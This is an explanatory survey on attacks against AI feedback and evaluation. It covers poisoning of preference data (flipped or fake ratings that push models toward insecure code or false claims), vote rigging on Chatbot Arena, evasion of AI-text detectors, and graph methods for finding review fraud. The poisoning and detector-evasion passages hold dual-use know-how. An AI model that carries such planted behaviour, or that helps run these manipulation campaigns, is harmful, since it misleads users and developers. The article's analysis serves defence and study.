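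Insecure code was the exception. The attacker rewarded programs that switched off a check on a website's identity, and the trained model left the check off in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is easier because the model can already write both versions, so the ratings only have to change which one it writes more often. If they are right, fake ratings threaten a model's habits more than its factual knowledge. The insecure code would also be harder to notice, because it still works.

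The paper describes the DPO results as comparable to those under KTO, which is hard to accept. It doesn't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but either is far below what KTO produced from the same data. The paper tested few settings, so this is weak evidence that DPO is safe, but it does mean the headline numbers apply to only one training method.

Their most important finding for defenders is that, for the financial news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings and much less on their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The proposed explanation is that ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract the poisoned ones, much as clean text doesn't counteract the backdoor triggers of Souly and colleagues. But on a real service, thousands of people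 ask about the stock market, and some would give a false answer a thumbs down. A general dataset probably contains very few ratings like that, so the experiment is better evidence about obscure claims than about popular ones.

### Annotators who flip labels

An annotator paid by a developer to compare answers usually can't choose the prompts or write the answers, but can mark the worse answer as better. Changing an existing label this way has a larger effect than adding a vote. In the opening example, changing a vote for a to a vote for b removes a push of 0.1 in one direction and adds a push of 0.9 in the other, for a total change of 1. For an evenly matched pair, the two pushes are 0.5 each, so the total is again 1.

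Early work showed that such attacks are possible. RLHFPoison, from 2023, flipped the labels on existing preference pairs. Best-of-Venom, from 2024, added new pairs that the attacker had written. PoisonBench, also from 2024, tested how vulnerable language models are to poisoned preference data. Hillel and colleagues point out that studies of preference poisoning typically gave the attacker control over both the prompt and the answer.

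*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of flipping labels depends heavily on which ones the attacker flips. The researchers trained small reward models on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety. They then flipped some of the labels, trained new models, and measured how often these gave the better of two answers a higher score. The table shows the results for a 1-billion-parameter model with 5% of the labels flipped.

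| Which labels were flipped | Safety score | General chat score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| A random 5% | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% chosen by the gap between the two answers' reward scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| The 5% most relevant to safety | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Flipping labels at random left the safety score unchanged. Choosing flips by the reward gap did broad damage and lowered the chat score nearly to chance. The Bradley-Terry arithmetic would suggest this result if the method picks the widest gaps, since the model is most confident about those pairs. The most precise attack used features inside the reward model that were associated with safety. It ranked the pairs by how strongly they showed those features, then flipped the labels of the top-ranked pairs. Flipping 0.5% of the labels, about 510, cut the safety score by nine points but the chat score by only 0.3, so a developer who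 tested only general quality would probably have missed the attack.

This attacker needs far more access than an annotator has, because ranking the pairs requires the full dataset and the internals of a reward model already trained on it. If 200 annotators split the work equally, each would also label about 510 pairs, but those pairs would be a nearly random selection, and random flips had almost no effect on safety.

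A coordinated group could do better by choosing which pairs to flip. A person doesn't need access to the model's internals to see that one answer refuses to help with a crime and the other gives instructions. If 10% of the annotators worked together and each flipped the most safety-relevant 5% of their own pairs, they would change 0.5% of the labels in the whole dataset while labelling the rest of their pairs honestly. Their choices would be less precise than those in the experiment, so the damage would probably be smaller. A second annotator would also be most likely to catch these flips, because these pairs have the most obvious right answers.

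The experiment measured reward models, not chatbots trained with them, so it doesn't show how much less safe those chatbots would be. Developers can also use the same ranking to remove harmful data. When Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs from the original data, the safety score rose from 92.3 to 94.2.

### How many labels an attacker needs

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, turned the constant swing from a flipped label into a theorem. They studied DPO for a simplified model in which a fixed list of features describes each answer and training adjusts one weight per feature. Flipping a label changes the slope of the training objective by a fixed vector, whatever the current weights are. To make training end at a chosen target, the attacker must find a set of labels whose vectors add up to cancel the honest data's resistance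 at that target. This gives a minimum number of flips:

flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

Here g is the slope of the honest objective at the attacker's target, which measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from that target. The constant β is a training setting, and 2β is the most that one flip can change the slope.

In the one-dimensional opening example, suppose the attacker wants a tie, which means a gap of zero. At that gap every vote has a push of 0.5, so the honest votes have a net push towards a of 900 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5 = 400. Each flip reduces this by 1, so the attacker needs 400 flips, which make the count 500 to 500. An attacker who can only add votes needs 800, because each added vote reduces the net push by only 0.5.

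With thousands of features, there may be no set of labels the attacker can flip to get the result they want, because they can only flip comparisons already in the dataset. Finding out whether such a set exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Yang and colleagues give two approximate methods, but both choose from all the labels in the dataset, and an annotator sees only some of them. The lower bound holds however clever the attacker is, so it is the more useful result for a defender.

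An attacker who adds new comparisons faces a different calculation. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how many additions would steer a model to a chosen target, under the generous assumption that the attacker knows the whole training setup and can write answers with any features required. For a system that trains a reward model and gives one answer per prompt, one of their results says that this many are enough, rounded up:

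(λw² + 2Nw) / 0.278

The bound depends on the number of honest comparisons (N), the size of the reward weights that the attacker wants (w), and a training setting that keeps the weights small (λ). It is a loose upper limit on how many fake comparisons the attacker needs. With w = 1, it allows for more than seven fake comparisons per honest one. The corresponding minimum that Nika and colleagues prove for DPO subtracts N, so it gives no useful limit for a large dataset. The theory therefore doesn't prove that a large dataset protects a developer against added comparisons, although Yang and colleagues describe this work as showing that an attacker needs a number of additions proportional to the original dataset.

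The theory of flipped labels is consistent with the finding that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, because only honest ratings that bear on the attacker's target make the attack harder. If those ratings double from a split of 900 to 100 to one of 1,800 to 200, the attacker needs twice as many flips, 800 in total. But ten thousand ratings of recipes and essays do almost nothing to counter a false claim about an invented animal. What matters is the attacker's share of ratings on the subject, so a small number may be enough if nobody else rates it. A limit on ratings per account will therefore protect popular subjects much better than obscure ones.

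### Moving a model up a leaderboard

On Arena, a voter doesn't know which models wrote the two answers, so an attacker who wants to promote one model must first recognise it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is easy. Asking a model for its name usually works, but Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity. The researchers instead collected answers from 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared. With well-chosen prompts, it distinguished most target models from the others with over 95% accuracy. Answer length alone also identified the target better than chance.

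They then simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes. The simulated attacker voted for the target model whenever the classifier detected it and otherwise didn't vote. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. The paper puts the number of votes needed for a one-place move at under 1,000, but its own results for the top five range from 163 to 3,125. Models at the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer honest votes. The lowest-ranked model tested rose four places with 381 votes.

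The attacker must also submit prompts for battles in which the target doesn't appear. The 696 votes required 45,000 prompts, or about 65 per vote, as expected if around 129 models were drawn equally often. If Arena now drew all 427 of its text models equally often, the same 696 votes would require almost 150,000 prompts. The true figure is lower if older models no longer appear in battles.

The effect of one vote on a model's score depends mostly on how many votes the model already has. If a model has n votes against evenly matched opponents and the other scores stay fixed, then by the same arithmetic as before, each extra win raises its score by 2/n, or about 350/n points on Arena's scale. A model with 20,000 votes needs about 400 fake wins to gain seven points, the size of the lead at the top in November 2026. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a new model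 can join the ranking once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. A model with 1,000 votes needs about 20 fake wins to gain the same seven points.

A score based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance alone could easily shift a new model's score as much as a small campaign would. Such a campaign is therefore almost impossible to prove from the score, but a seven-point lead at that stage is also weak evidence that the model is better. Rankings can be fragile even without new votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that on most of the platforms in one study, removing less than 0.3% of the ratings was enough to change the top model.

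### Votes on other models' battles

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can change a target model's rank without waiting for it to appear in a matchup, which would be inefficient. The leaderboard software fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank.

For example, suppose an attacker wants to promote model T over its rival R. T has split 1,000 votes evenly with model X, and R has beaten X by 550 to 450. Voters have never compared T and R directly. The fitted ratings put T level with X, and R about 35 points above both. The attacker then adds 101 fake votes for X over R, which changes that count to 550 to 551. R drops just below X, and therefore below T, even though none of the fake votes involved T.

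Min and colleagues simulated an attack on a leaderboard using about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. The attacker identified both models in each battle and cast whichever vote would help the target model most. With 20,000 extra votes, the target rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the target's own battles. Even when the target appeared in none of the new battles, it rose five or six places. They write in the abstract that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but the largest gain, 15 places, came in a demonstration that added about 27,000.

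These gains also came well below the top of the leaderboard. In several of the tests, the target started at around 92nd out of 129, where a small change in score can move a model past many others. Huang and colleagues' results for the top five better indicate how hard it is to reach first place.

The attack was weaker under realistic conditions but still worked. In a smaller simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker had to identify the models with a trained classifier. The target models rose about five places on average when the attacker had the voting history, and about three when it had only the published scores. Adding 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the gain by only one place on average.

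### What the defences cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to the platform, then called Chatbot Arena, in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. They divide the attacker's costs into three parts:

cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of the classifier

With no defences, an attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing per action, so the attack costs about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier. Arena always had more protection than that. It already used Cloudflare's bot protection, limits on how fast a user can act, and detection of malicious users, and in 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. Logins raise the price of each account, rate limits raise the number of accounts needed, and reCAPTCHA raises the price of each action.

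Of the defenses considered, ignoring or down-weighting any prompt that someone had already used would cost an attacker the most. The attacker would need a new prompt and a new classifier for each action, at about $2.20 per action. Moving the second-placed model to first would take 45,000 prompts and cost about $99,000. A wealthy company could afford this, but it is over 200 times the cost without any defense.

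That estimate holds only if the attacker needs a new classifier for every prompt, and Min and colleagues found that this isn't necessary. Their single classifier for 25 models identified the right one about 79% of the time on prompts it had never seen, and attacks based on it still worked. Huang and colleagues note that a model's owner can recognize its answers even more cheaply, by logging everything the model writes and looking up each answer, or by adding a hidden statistical mark to the text. The company that gains most from a higher rank can therefore avoid most of this cost.

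Huang and colleagues also tested a way to detect suspicious voters. For each user, the platform calculates how probable that user's votes would be if they followed the same preferences as everyone else's, and flags users whose votes are very improbable. This caught attackers who voted at random in battles that didn't include the target model, but failed when the attacker followed the public ranking in those battles.

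The paper proposes catching attackers by publishing a slightly altered ranking. Honest voters judge the answers and are unaffected, but an attacker who copies the published order also copies its errors. Larger alterations made the attacker easier to detect but the public ranking less accurate. Detection also requires many votes from one account, so an attacker can weaken the defence by spreading votes over many accounts. The paper concedes that no defence would stop someone who hired enough real people.

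The attack on other models' battles was even harder to detect. Min and colleagues found that the same test caught the version that uses the voting history, but when the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain. The version that uses only published scores was difficult to detect even without these normal votes.

They also tried filtering by vote instead of by voter, discarding any vote against a model that past results gave more than a 70% chance of winning. This removes the votes that shift ratings most, but the targets still rose six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The attacker can use battles between closely rated models, where neither result would be surprising, and the leaderboard has many of these. A serious side effect is that the filter would also discard honest votes.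 If one model had beaten another 900 times to 100, every further vote for the losing model would be rejected, so existing leads would grow and a mistaken early ranking would become harder to correct.

### Has anyone done it?

All of these attacks were simulated. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking, and there doesn't seem to be a confirmed public case of a fake-vote campaign there since. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the platform's operators are almost the only people who could detect such a campaign, and the most successful simulated attackers looked much like ordinary voters.

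The best-known distortion of the ranking didn't require any fake votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 model that it had tuned to appeal to human voters, and it reached second place. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled the model as experimental, but many people assumed it was the released version. The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen. As far as anyone knows, the votes came from real people voting for what they preferred, so none of the checks on voters would have flagged them.

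## What the text of a single item reveals

When a new visitor posts a comment, a website's operators have little except the text to judge it by. The same is true for developers filtering most web pages for pretraining. Research on how much the text alone reveals began with hotel reviews, years before chatbots could write them.

### Fakes that people wrote

For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, one dollar each to write a glowing review of one of 20 Chicago hotels for the hotel's marketing department. They compared these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, matched for length. They excluded TripAdvisor reviews by first-time authors, which were more likely to be fraudulent.

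Three students judged 160 of the reviews and got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right. Guessing would give 50%, and only the first student did significantly better than that. All three were too trusting, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake, although half were.

Simple software did much better. A classifier that gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words, then adds up the weights, was 89.6% accurate on hotels that were not in its training data. Adding 80 psychological word categories raised this to 89.8%, which was not a significant improvement. The paid writers mentioned husbands, vacations and luxury more often, and used "I" and "my" more. Genuine guests wrote more about prices, bathrooms, floors and location. Ott and colleagues link the spatial detail in genuine reviews to earlier findings that liars have trouble inventing it.

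The method did much worse on a real platform. *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) tested it on Yelp reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants. The study counted a review as fake if Yelp's filter, whose workings are secret, had removed it from the main listing. The table gives the word-pair classifier's accuracy on test sets that were half fake.

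| Reviews | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Paid hotel fakes, as Ott and colleagues reported | 89.6% |
| Paid hotel fakes, as Mukherjee and colleagues reran the test | 88.8% |
| Yelp restaurants | 67.8% |
| Yelp hotels | 64.4% |
| Yelp hotels, limited to popular hotels and 4–5 stars | 64.9% |
| Trained on the paid fakes, tested on Yelp hotels | 53–55% |

Even the 67.8% figure overstates how useful the classifier would be in practice. On the restaurant reviews, it caught 79% of the fakes but also flagged about 44% of the rest. Yelp had filtered 14% of the restaurant reviews, and at that rate only about 23% of the reviews the classifier flagged would be fake.

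Mukherjee and colleagues found that word frequencies differed considerably between the paid fakes and genuine reviews, but much less between Yelp's filtered and unfiltered reviews. They suggest that people paid a dollar to review an unfamiliar hotel don't try very hard, whereas real fraudsters know the business and have a reason to be convincing.

That may be right, but nobody knows which of the Yelp reviews were fake. The paper supports Yelp's labels by showing that the filtered reviewers behaved oddly, for example by posting many reviews in one day. This argument is partly circular. If Yelp filters by behaviour, as the paper suggests, then behaviour will match the labels even where the filter is wrong, and wording will look like a weak signal even if it is a good one. The 67.8% therefore measures agreement with Yelp's filter, which may differ from accuracy at detecting fake reviews. The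 experiment does show that a classifier trained on one kind of fake can be nearly useless on another.

### Fakes that a language model wrote

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran three studies on the same 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. They took 25 at random from Amazon and had ChatGPT-o1 write the other 25, telling it to imitate the varied lengths, casual tone and typing errors of real reviews.

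In the first study, 288 British adults judged every review and were right 50.8% of the time. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the fakes. People who were more confident, or who knew more about language models, were no more accurate.

The second study gave seven general chat models the same task, three times per review. Their accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%, and on average they identified 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 labelled every review real. ChatGPT-o1, which had written the fakes, identified a fake in one of 75 attempts.

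The third study looked for the cues behind these judgements. The more stars a review gave, the more likely people were to call it fake, so they did better on enthusiastic fakes and worse on enthusiastic real reviews. The chat models judged almost all reviews to be real, especially long ones, so they did well on long real reviews and badly on long fakes.

The paper's subtitle calls fake reviews "indistinguishable to humans and machines", but the evidence on machines is limited. All 25 fakes came from one model with one set of instructions, and the study didn't include detectors trained for the task, which do far better.

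### How AI-text detectors and watermarks work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and text from such models tends to consist of high-probability words. The simplest version, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes, averages the logarithm of those probabilities over the n words of a text:

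score = (1/n) × Σ log P(word | the words before it)

A higher predictability score suggests that a machine wrote the text, but people also write predictable text, such as legal notices. Binoculars, a more refined detector, compares two models' predictions to correct for passages that would be surprising or predictable whoever wrote them.

Other detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples. The company Pangram trains its detector on human texts paired with closely matching AI-written texts, so that the network can't rely on differences in subject to tell them apart. It then repeatedly trains the detector on the cases that are hardest for it to classify, which is meant to push false alarms towards zero.

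A watermark is a signal that a language model's developer adds to text as the model writes it. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can measure what share of a text's words come from the favoured halves. In text without the watermark, that share should be about 50%.

Suppose the watermark raises the share of favoured words from 50% to 60%. A 30-word review would then contain about 18 favoured words instead of 15, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 3 either way. A 900-word article would contain 540 instead of 450, and chance moves that count by only about 15. The Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged 30 words, and they note that current watermarks don't work on texts that short.

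Web pages are often long enough for a watermark to be detected, but whoever runs the model has to add one. An operator can run an open model without a watermark, so a missing watermark isn't evidence that a person wrote the text. Rewriting can also replace the words that carry the signal. According to Pangram's *AI Education*, which promotes a competing method, rewriting tools can remove SynthID, Google's watermark for text from its Gemini models.

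### How accurate the detectors are

Detector companies advertise near-perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collects their claims, including 99.98% for Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero. Independent tests partly support these numbers when nobody has tried to hide the text's origin. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), for example, reports that both detectors correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models.

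For reviews, the most useful test is in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025). They matched 1,992 human passages from before 2020 with passages from four language models, then ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. The table shows their results for Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words. The ranges cover the four models.

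| Detector | Human reviews flagged | AI reviews missed | AI reviews missed after rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 2.5–5% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0–1.6% | 4–9% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 64–68% |
| RoBERTa, an open detector trained on GPT-2 text | 31% | 26–51% | 43–58% |

The first two columns of results show each detector at its best, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used for testing. On Amazon reviews of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human reviews as AI and missed at most 1.5% of the AI ones. GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.0% and missed up to 13%. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these short texts.

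Jabarian and Imas recommend deciding how many false alarms are acceptable, then setting the threshold to match. With false alarms limited to 0.5% across all their genres, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of AI passages, and Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, depending on the model. GPTZero missed all of them, because about 0.7% of human passages scored as high as AI text and it could stay under the limit only by flagging nothing. With a limit of 1%, it missed less than 3%.

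The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught nearly every AI passage written from a plain request. But when a model imitated an author's style from five samples, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing.

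A detector that raised no false alarms in 495 passages could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. At that upper rate, it would wrongly flag around 13 million human-written pages in one monthly Common Crawl archive.

Rewriting tools vary widely in how well they evade detection. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), a "humanize" rewrite of DeepSeek text cut the accuracy of three detectors from 94–99.7% to 52–71%. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, examined 11 commercial tools on a public leaderboard that runs their output through seven commercial detectors. The average probability of human authorship that the detectors assigned ranged from 0.13 for the tool undetectable-ai to 0.96 for the highest-scoring tool. Pangram's good result against StealthGPT is therefore weak evidence that it would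 detect text from other tools.

Rewriting can also damage the operator's message. Every tool changed or dropped a number, name or quoted phrase in at least 35% of the texts that contained one.

Detectors based on predictability did badly on text from newer models. Wang and colleagues took passages by American government agencies and had language models rewrite them in a stereotypical AI style while keeping the facts. On rewrites by 2026 models, Binoculars and a similar detector, Fast-DetectGPT, had AUCs of 0.37 and 0.39, which means they tended to score the human originals as more machine-like than the rewrites. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between options, had an AUC of 0.94 on the full set of rewrites when the researchers asked it who had written each text. This fell to 0.86 after a humanizer had reworked the rewrites. At the standard threshold, however, Jev also labeled 24%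 of the human originals as AI-written.

Detectors are harder to test on published articles because nobody knows for certain which ones AI wrote, but their results can be compared with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) took 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human, and ran GPTZero on them. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, nearly all of which Pangram called AI and GPTZero called human. Some of these may mix AI and human writing, which neither label describes well, and newer versions of the detectors may agree more often. Still, a disagreement rate of 12% is far higher than the error rates in the benchmark tests would suggest.

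### The limit for a single text

No detector can separate human text from machine text if the two are too much alike. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much they differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

If a detector flags a share x of human texts, it can flag at most x + TV of machine texts, and never more than all of them. Averaging this ceiling over every value of x from 0 to 1 gives a limit on the AUC, which Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2023 and the survey *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) discusses:

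AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The best possible AUC is 0.995 at a distance of 0.9, 0.875 at 0.5, and 0.595 at 0.1. At a distance of 0.1, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 11% of machine texts.

The formula can also be used to calculate a minimum distance from a measured AUC. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram's AUC on reviews was never below 0.997, which implies a distance of at least 0.92 between those human and AI reviews, so plain chatbot output in 2025 was far from the limit. But the distance also depends on how an operator uses the model, and imitating a real author probably reduces it. Epoch AI's results don't show whether the imitations came close to the limit or whether the detectors hadn't been trained on enough text of that kind.

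The limit is much less restrictive when a detector can judge many texts from one source together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that if human and machine text differ at all, enough samples will bring the AUC as close to 1 as desired. The same formula applies, but TV now measures the distance between collections of n samples, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

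Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of an operator's machine-written reviews and 50% of human ones. Checking a single review for it gives an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Counting how often it appears across 100 independent reviews from one source raises the AUC to about 0.92, and across 400 reviews to about 0.998.

An operator's texts usually aren't independent, since they may share a subject or a prompt. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes an extension of the theorem to dependent samples. Evidence in the theorem grows with the number of sentences, so a long page also provides more than a short review. To combine reviews, though, the defender must already know which ones belong together. An operator can hide this by posting each review from a new account, unless the defender can link them another way, such as by finding similar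 meaning across many items.

### What a perfect AI detector would miss

Even a perfect AI detector would be poor at identifying fraud, because honest people also write with AI and some fraudsters don't. Meng and colleagues note that genuine customers may use a chatbot to describe their experience better. Jabarian and Imas give the example of a non-native speaker who has a model rephrase a draft. Established newspapers also publish AI-written articles, usually without disclosing it.

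*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* argues that nobody can yet enforce a rule that allows light AI editing but bans AI authorship. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught 91–94% of text that a model had written from scratch, but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten. These detectors would therefore often miss a human draft polished with AI, whether it came from an honest reviewer or a fraudster.

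The value of an AI label as evidence of fraud depends on who uses AI:

odds of fraud after a flag = odds before × (share of fakes written with AI ÷ share of honest texts written with AI)

If 10% of reviews are fake and fraudsters write 70% of those with AI, a perfect detector of AI-written text would find 70% of the fakes. But the share of flagged reviews that are fake would fall quickly as honest reviewers started using AI too.

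| Honest reviews written with AI | Flagged reviews that are fake |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 89% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 10% |

In the last row, the flag provides no information, since a flagged review is as likely to be fake as one picked at random. A better detector wouldn't help, because this one is already perfect. Proof that the reviewer bought the product would help, however the review was written.

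Meng and colleagues' experiment has the same mismatch. They told participants to flag suspicious fake reviews but counted only the AI-written ones as fake. They cite a British government study that found at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms is probably fake. If that holds for their Amazon sample, two or three of the 25 "real" reviews were fakes written by people, and participants lost a point for flagging them.

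A classifier could instead look for signs of deception, as Ott and colleagues' did. Theirs was helped by the lack of spatial detail in fake reviews, but a language model can now easily add that detail by taking a room's layout from the hotel's website or other guests' reviews.

AI detectors can still make campaigns more expensive. If a platform rejects AI text and rewriting tools can't disguise it, the operator has to go back to paying people to write. Ott and colleagues needed about two weeks and $400 in payments to collect 400 fakes. Checking a review is much cheaper, with Jabarian and Imas putting Pangram's fee at about 0.4 cents for an Amazon review.

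Checking a pretraining corpus is harder to justify financially. At Pangram's 2025 fee of 2.3 cents for a news article, checking one month of Common Crawl would cost about $50 million. A developer could reduce the cost by filtering the pages first or training a cheaper detector, and might want to remove AI text for other reasons. But this would also remove honest AI-written pages, and a small campaign could avoid detection by hiring writers. At the per-word rate Ott and colleagues paid in 2011, 250 pages of 1,000 words each would cost about $2,200.

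## What review-fraud detection finds in accounts, targets and timing

Fake reviews have to go to the products whose sellers paid for them, even if an operator words each one differently. Sellers want a few products to get many good ratings quickly. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021), which surveyed 36 agents and 38 paid reviewers, describes agents who earn a commission from sellers for recruiting people to write five-star reviews. Accounts take money or effort to set up, so operators reuse them across jobs. As a result, the same accounts rate the same products at about the same time.

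Honest customers rarely review as many of the same products as paid reviewers do. Suppose a shop sells 10,000 products and two customers each review ten of them at random. On average, they will have 0.01 products in common. Two paid reviewers who each take ten jobs at random from the same list of 50 products will average two in common, 200 times as many. Real customers don't choose at random, and many buy the same best-sellers, so a detector has to give less weight to shared reviews of popular products.

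### From single reviewers to groups

The survey *Fraud Review Detection* (Shehnepoor, Togneri and colleagues, 2021) traces the field to a 2008 paper by Nitin Jindal and Bing Liu, who sorted the evidence into features of the review, the reviewer and the product, such as how far a rating differs from the others. Later detectors added features such as how many reviews an account has posted and what share are negative.

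These features describe one account at a time, so an operator can evade them by making each account look ordinary. Researchers therefore began to look for groups. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes work on "co-bursting", in which several fake reviewers become active on the same products within a short period. Independent customers would rarely review the same products so close together in time.

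CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook used against fake Likes, searches for a strict version of this pattern called lockstep. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, define it with four numbers. A group of at least n accounts and at least m targets is in lockstep if

every target has ratings from at least ρ × n of the accounts within some period of length Δt.

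The period can be different for each target, and ρ allows some accounts to skip some targets. For example, with n = 50, m = 10, ρ = 0.5 and Δt = 30 days, the smallest qualifying group is 50 accounts and 10 targets, where at least 25 of the accounts rate each target within 30 days.

Checking every possible group would take far too long, so CopyCatch starts from one target, adjusts the time window, and enlarges the group as far as it can. This is fast enough for a very large site, but it can miss groups. An operator can also spread the work over a longer period to avoid detection. He, Kapravelos and colleagues cite an earlier study in which sellers of Facebook Likes evaded such detectors by imitating normal users and avoiding bursts.

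### Finding a dense block

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, ignored timing and used only the review graph, a network that joins each reviewer to the products they reviewed. Their algorithm looks for a set of accounts and products with unusually many reviews between them. The score of a set S is

g(S) = f(S) / |S|

where |S| is the number of accounts and products in the set and f(S) is the total weight of the reviews between them. A review of a product that has d reviews in the whole graph has a weight of 1 / ln(d + 5), so reviews of popular products count for less. The formula can also include other evidence, such as suspicious wording.

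For example, suppose four fake accounts have each reviewed three products, P, Q and R, whose sellers paid for the reviews. Eight honest people have each reviewed two more popular products, K and L. As camouflage, two of the fake accounts also review K and the other two review L. The graph has 12 accounts, five products and 32 reviews. P, Q and R have four reviews each, so each of those reviews has a weight of 1 / ln 9, or 0.455. K and L have ten reviews each, so each of those has a weight of 1 / ln 15, or 0.369.

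The algorithm starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the account or product whose remaining reviews have the least total weight. An honest person's two reviews total 0.74, a fake account's four total 1.73, and each product's reviews total even more, so the algorithm removes the eight honest people first. K and L then have only two reviews each, so it removes them next. It continues until nothing is left, then returns the set that had the highest score along the way.

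| What remains | Score if all reviews count equally | Score with lower weights for popular products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 1.88 | 0.756 |
| Fake accounts and all five products | 1.78 | 0.771 |
| The same without K | 1.75 | 0.775 |
| Fake accounts with P, Q and R | 1.71 | 0.780 |
| The same without one fake account | 1.50 | 0.683 |

With the lower weights, the score peaks when only the four fake accounts and the three products with paid reviews remain. If all reviews counted equally, the score would be highest before anything was removed, and the algorithm would flag every account and product.

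The camouflage doesn't reduce the fraud block's score, because the extra reviews go to products outside the block and a review's weight depends only on how many reviews its product has. Hooi and colleagues prove that this holds for any weighting based on product popularity. It would not hold for a weighting based on account activity, because a fake account could make its paid reviews count for less by posting many others.

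Camouflage can still cause innocent products to be flagged. If all four fake accounts reviewed both K and L, the highest-scoring set would be the fraud block plus K and L, with a score of 0.92. It would contain every fake account, but two of its five products would be innocent. If K and L had 200 reviews each, their weights would be too low for the set to include them.

### How much fraud can stay hidden

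The algorithm doesn't always find the highest-scoring set, but the set it returns always scores at least half as high. In the best set, each member's reviews must have a total weight at least equal to the set's score, because otherwise removing that member would raise the score. When the algorithm first removes a member of the best set, every other remaining account and product has at least as much weight as that member. Adding up these weights counts each review at most twice, once for its account and once for its product, so the set at that moment scores at least half as much as the best one.

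From this, Hooi and colleagues derive a limit on how many fake reviews can escape detection:

fake reviews ≤ 2 × (a + p) × g × ln(a/λ + 5)

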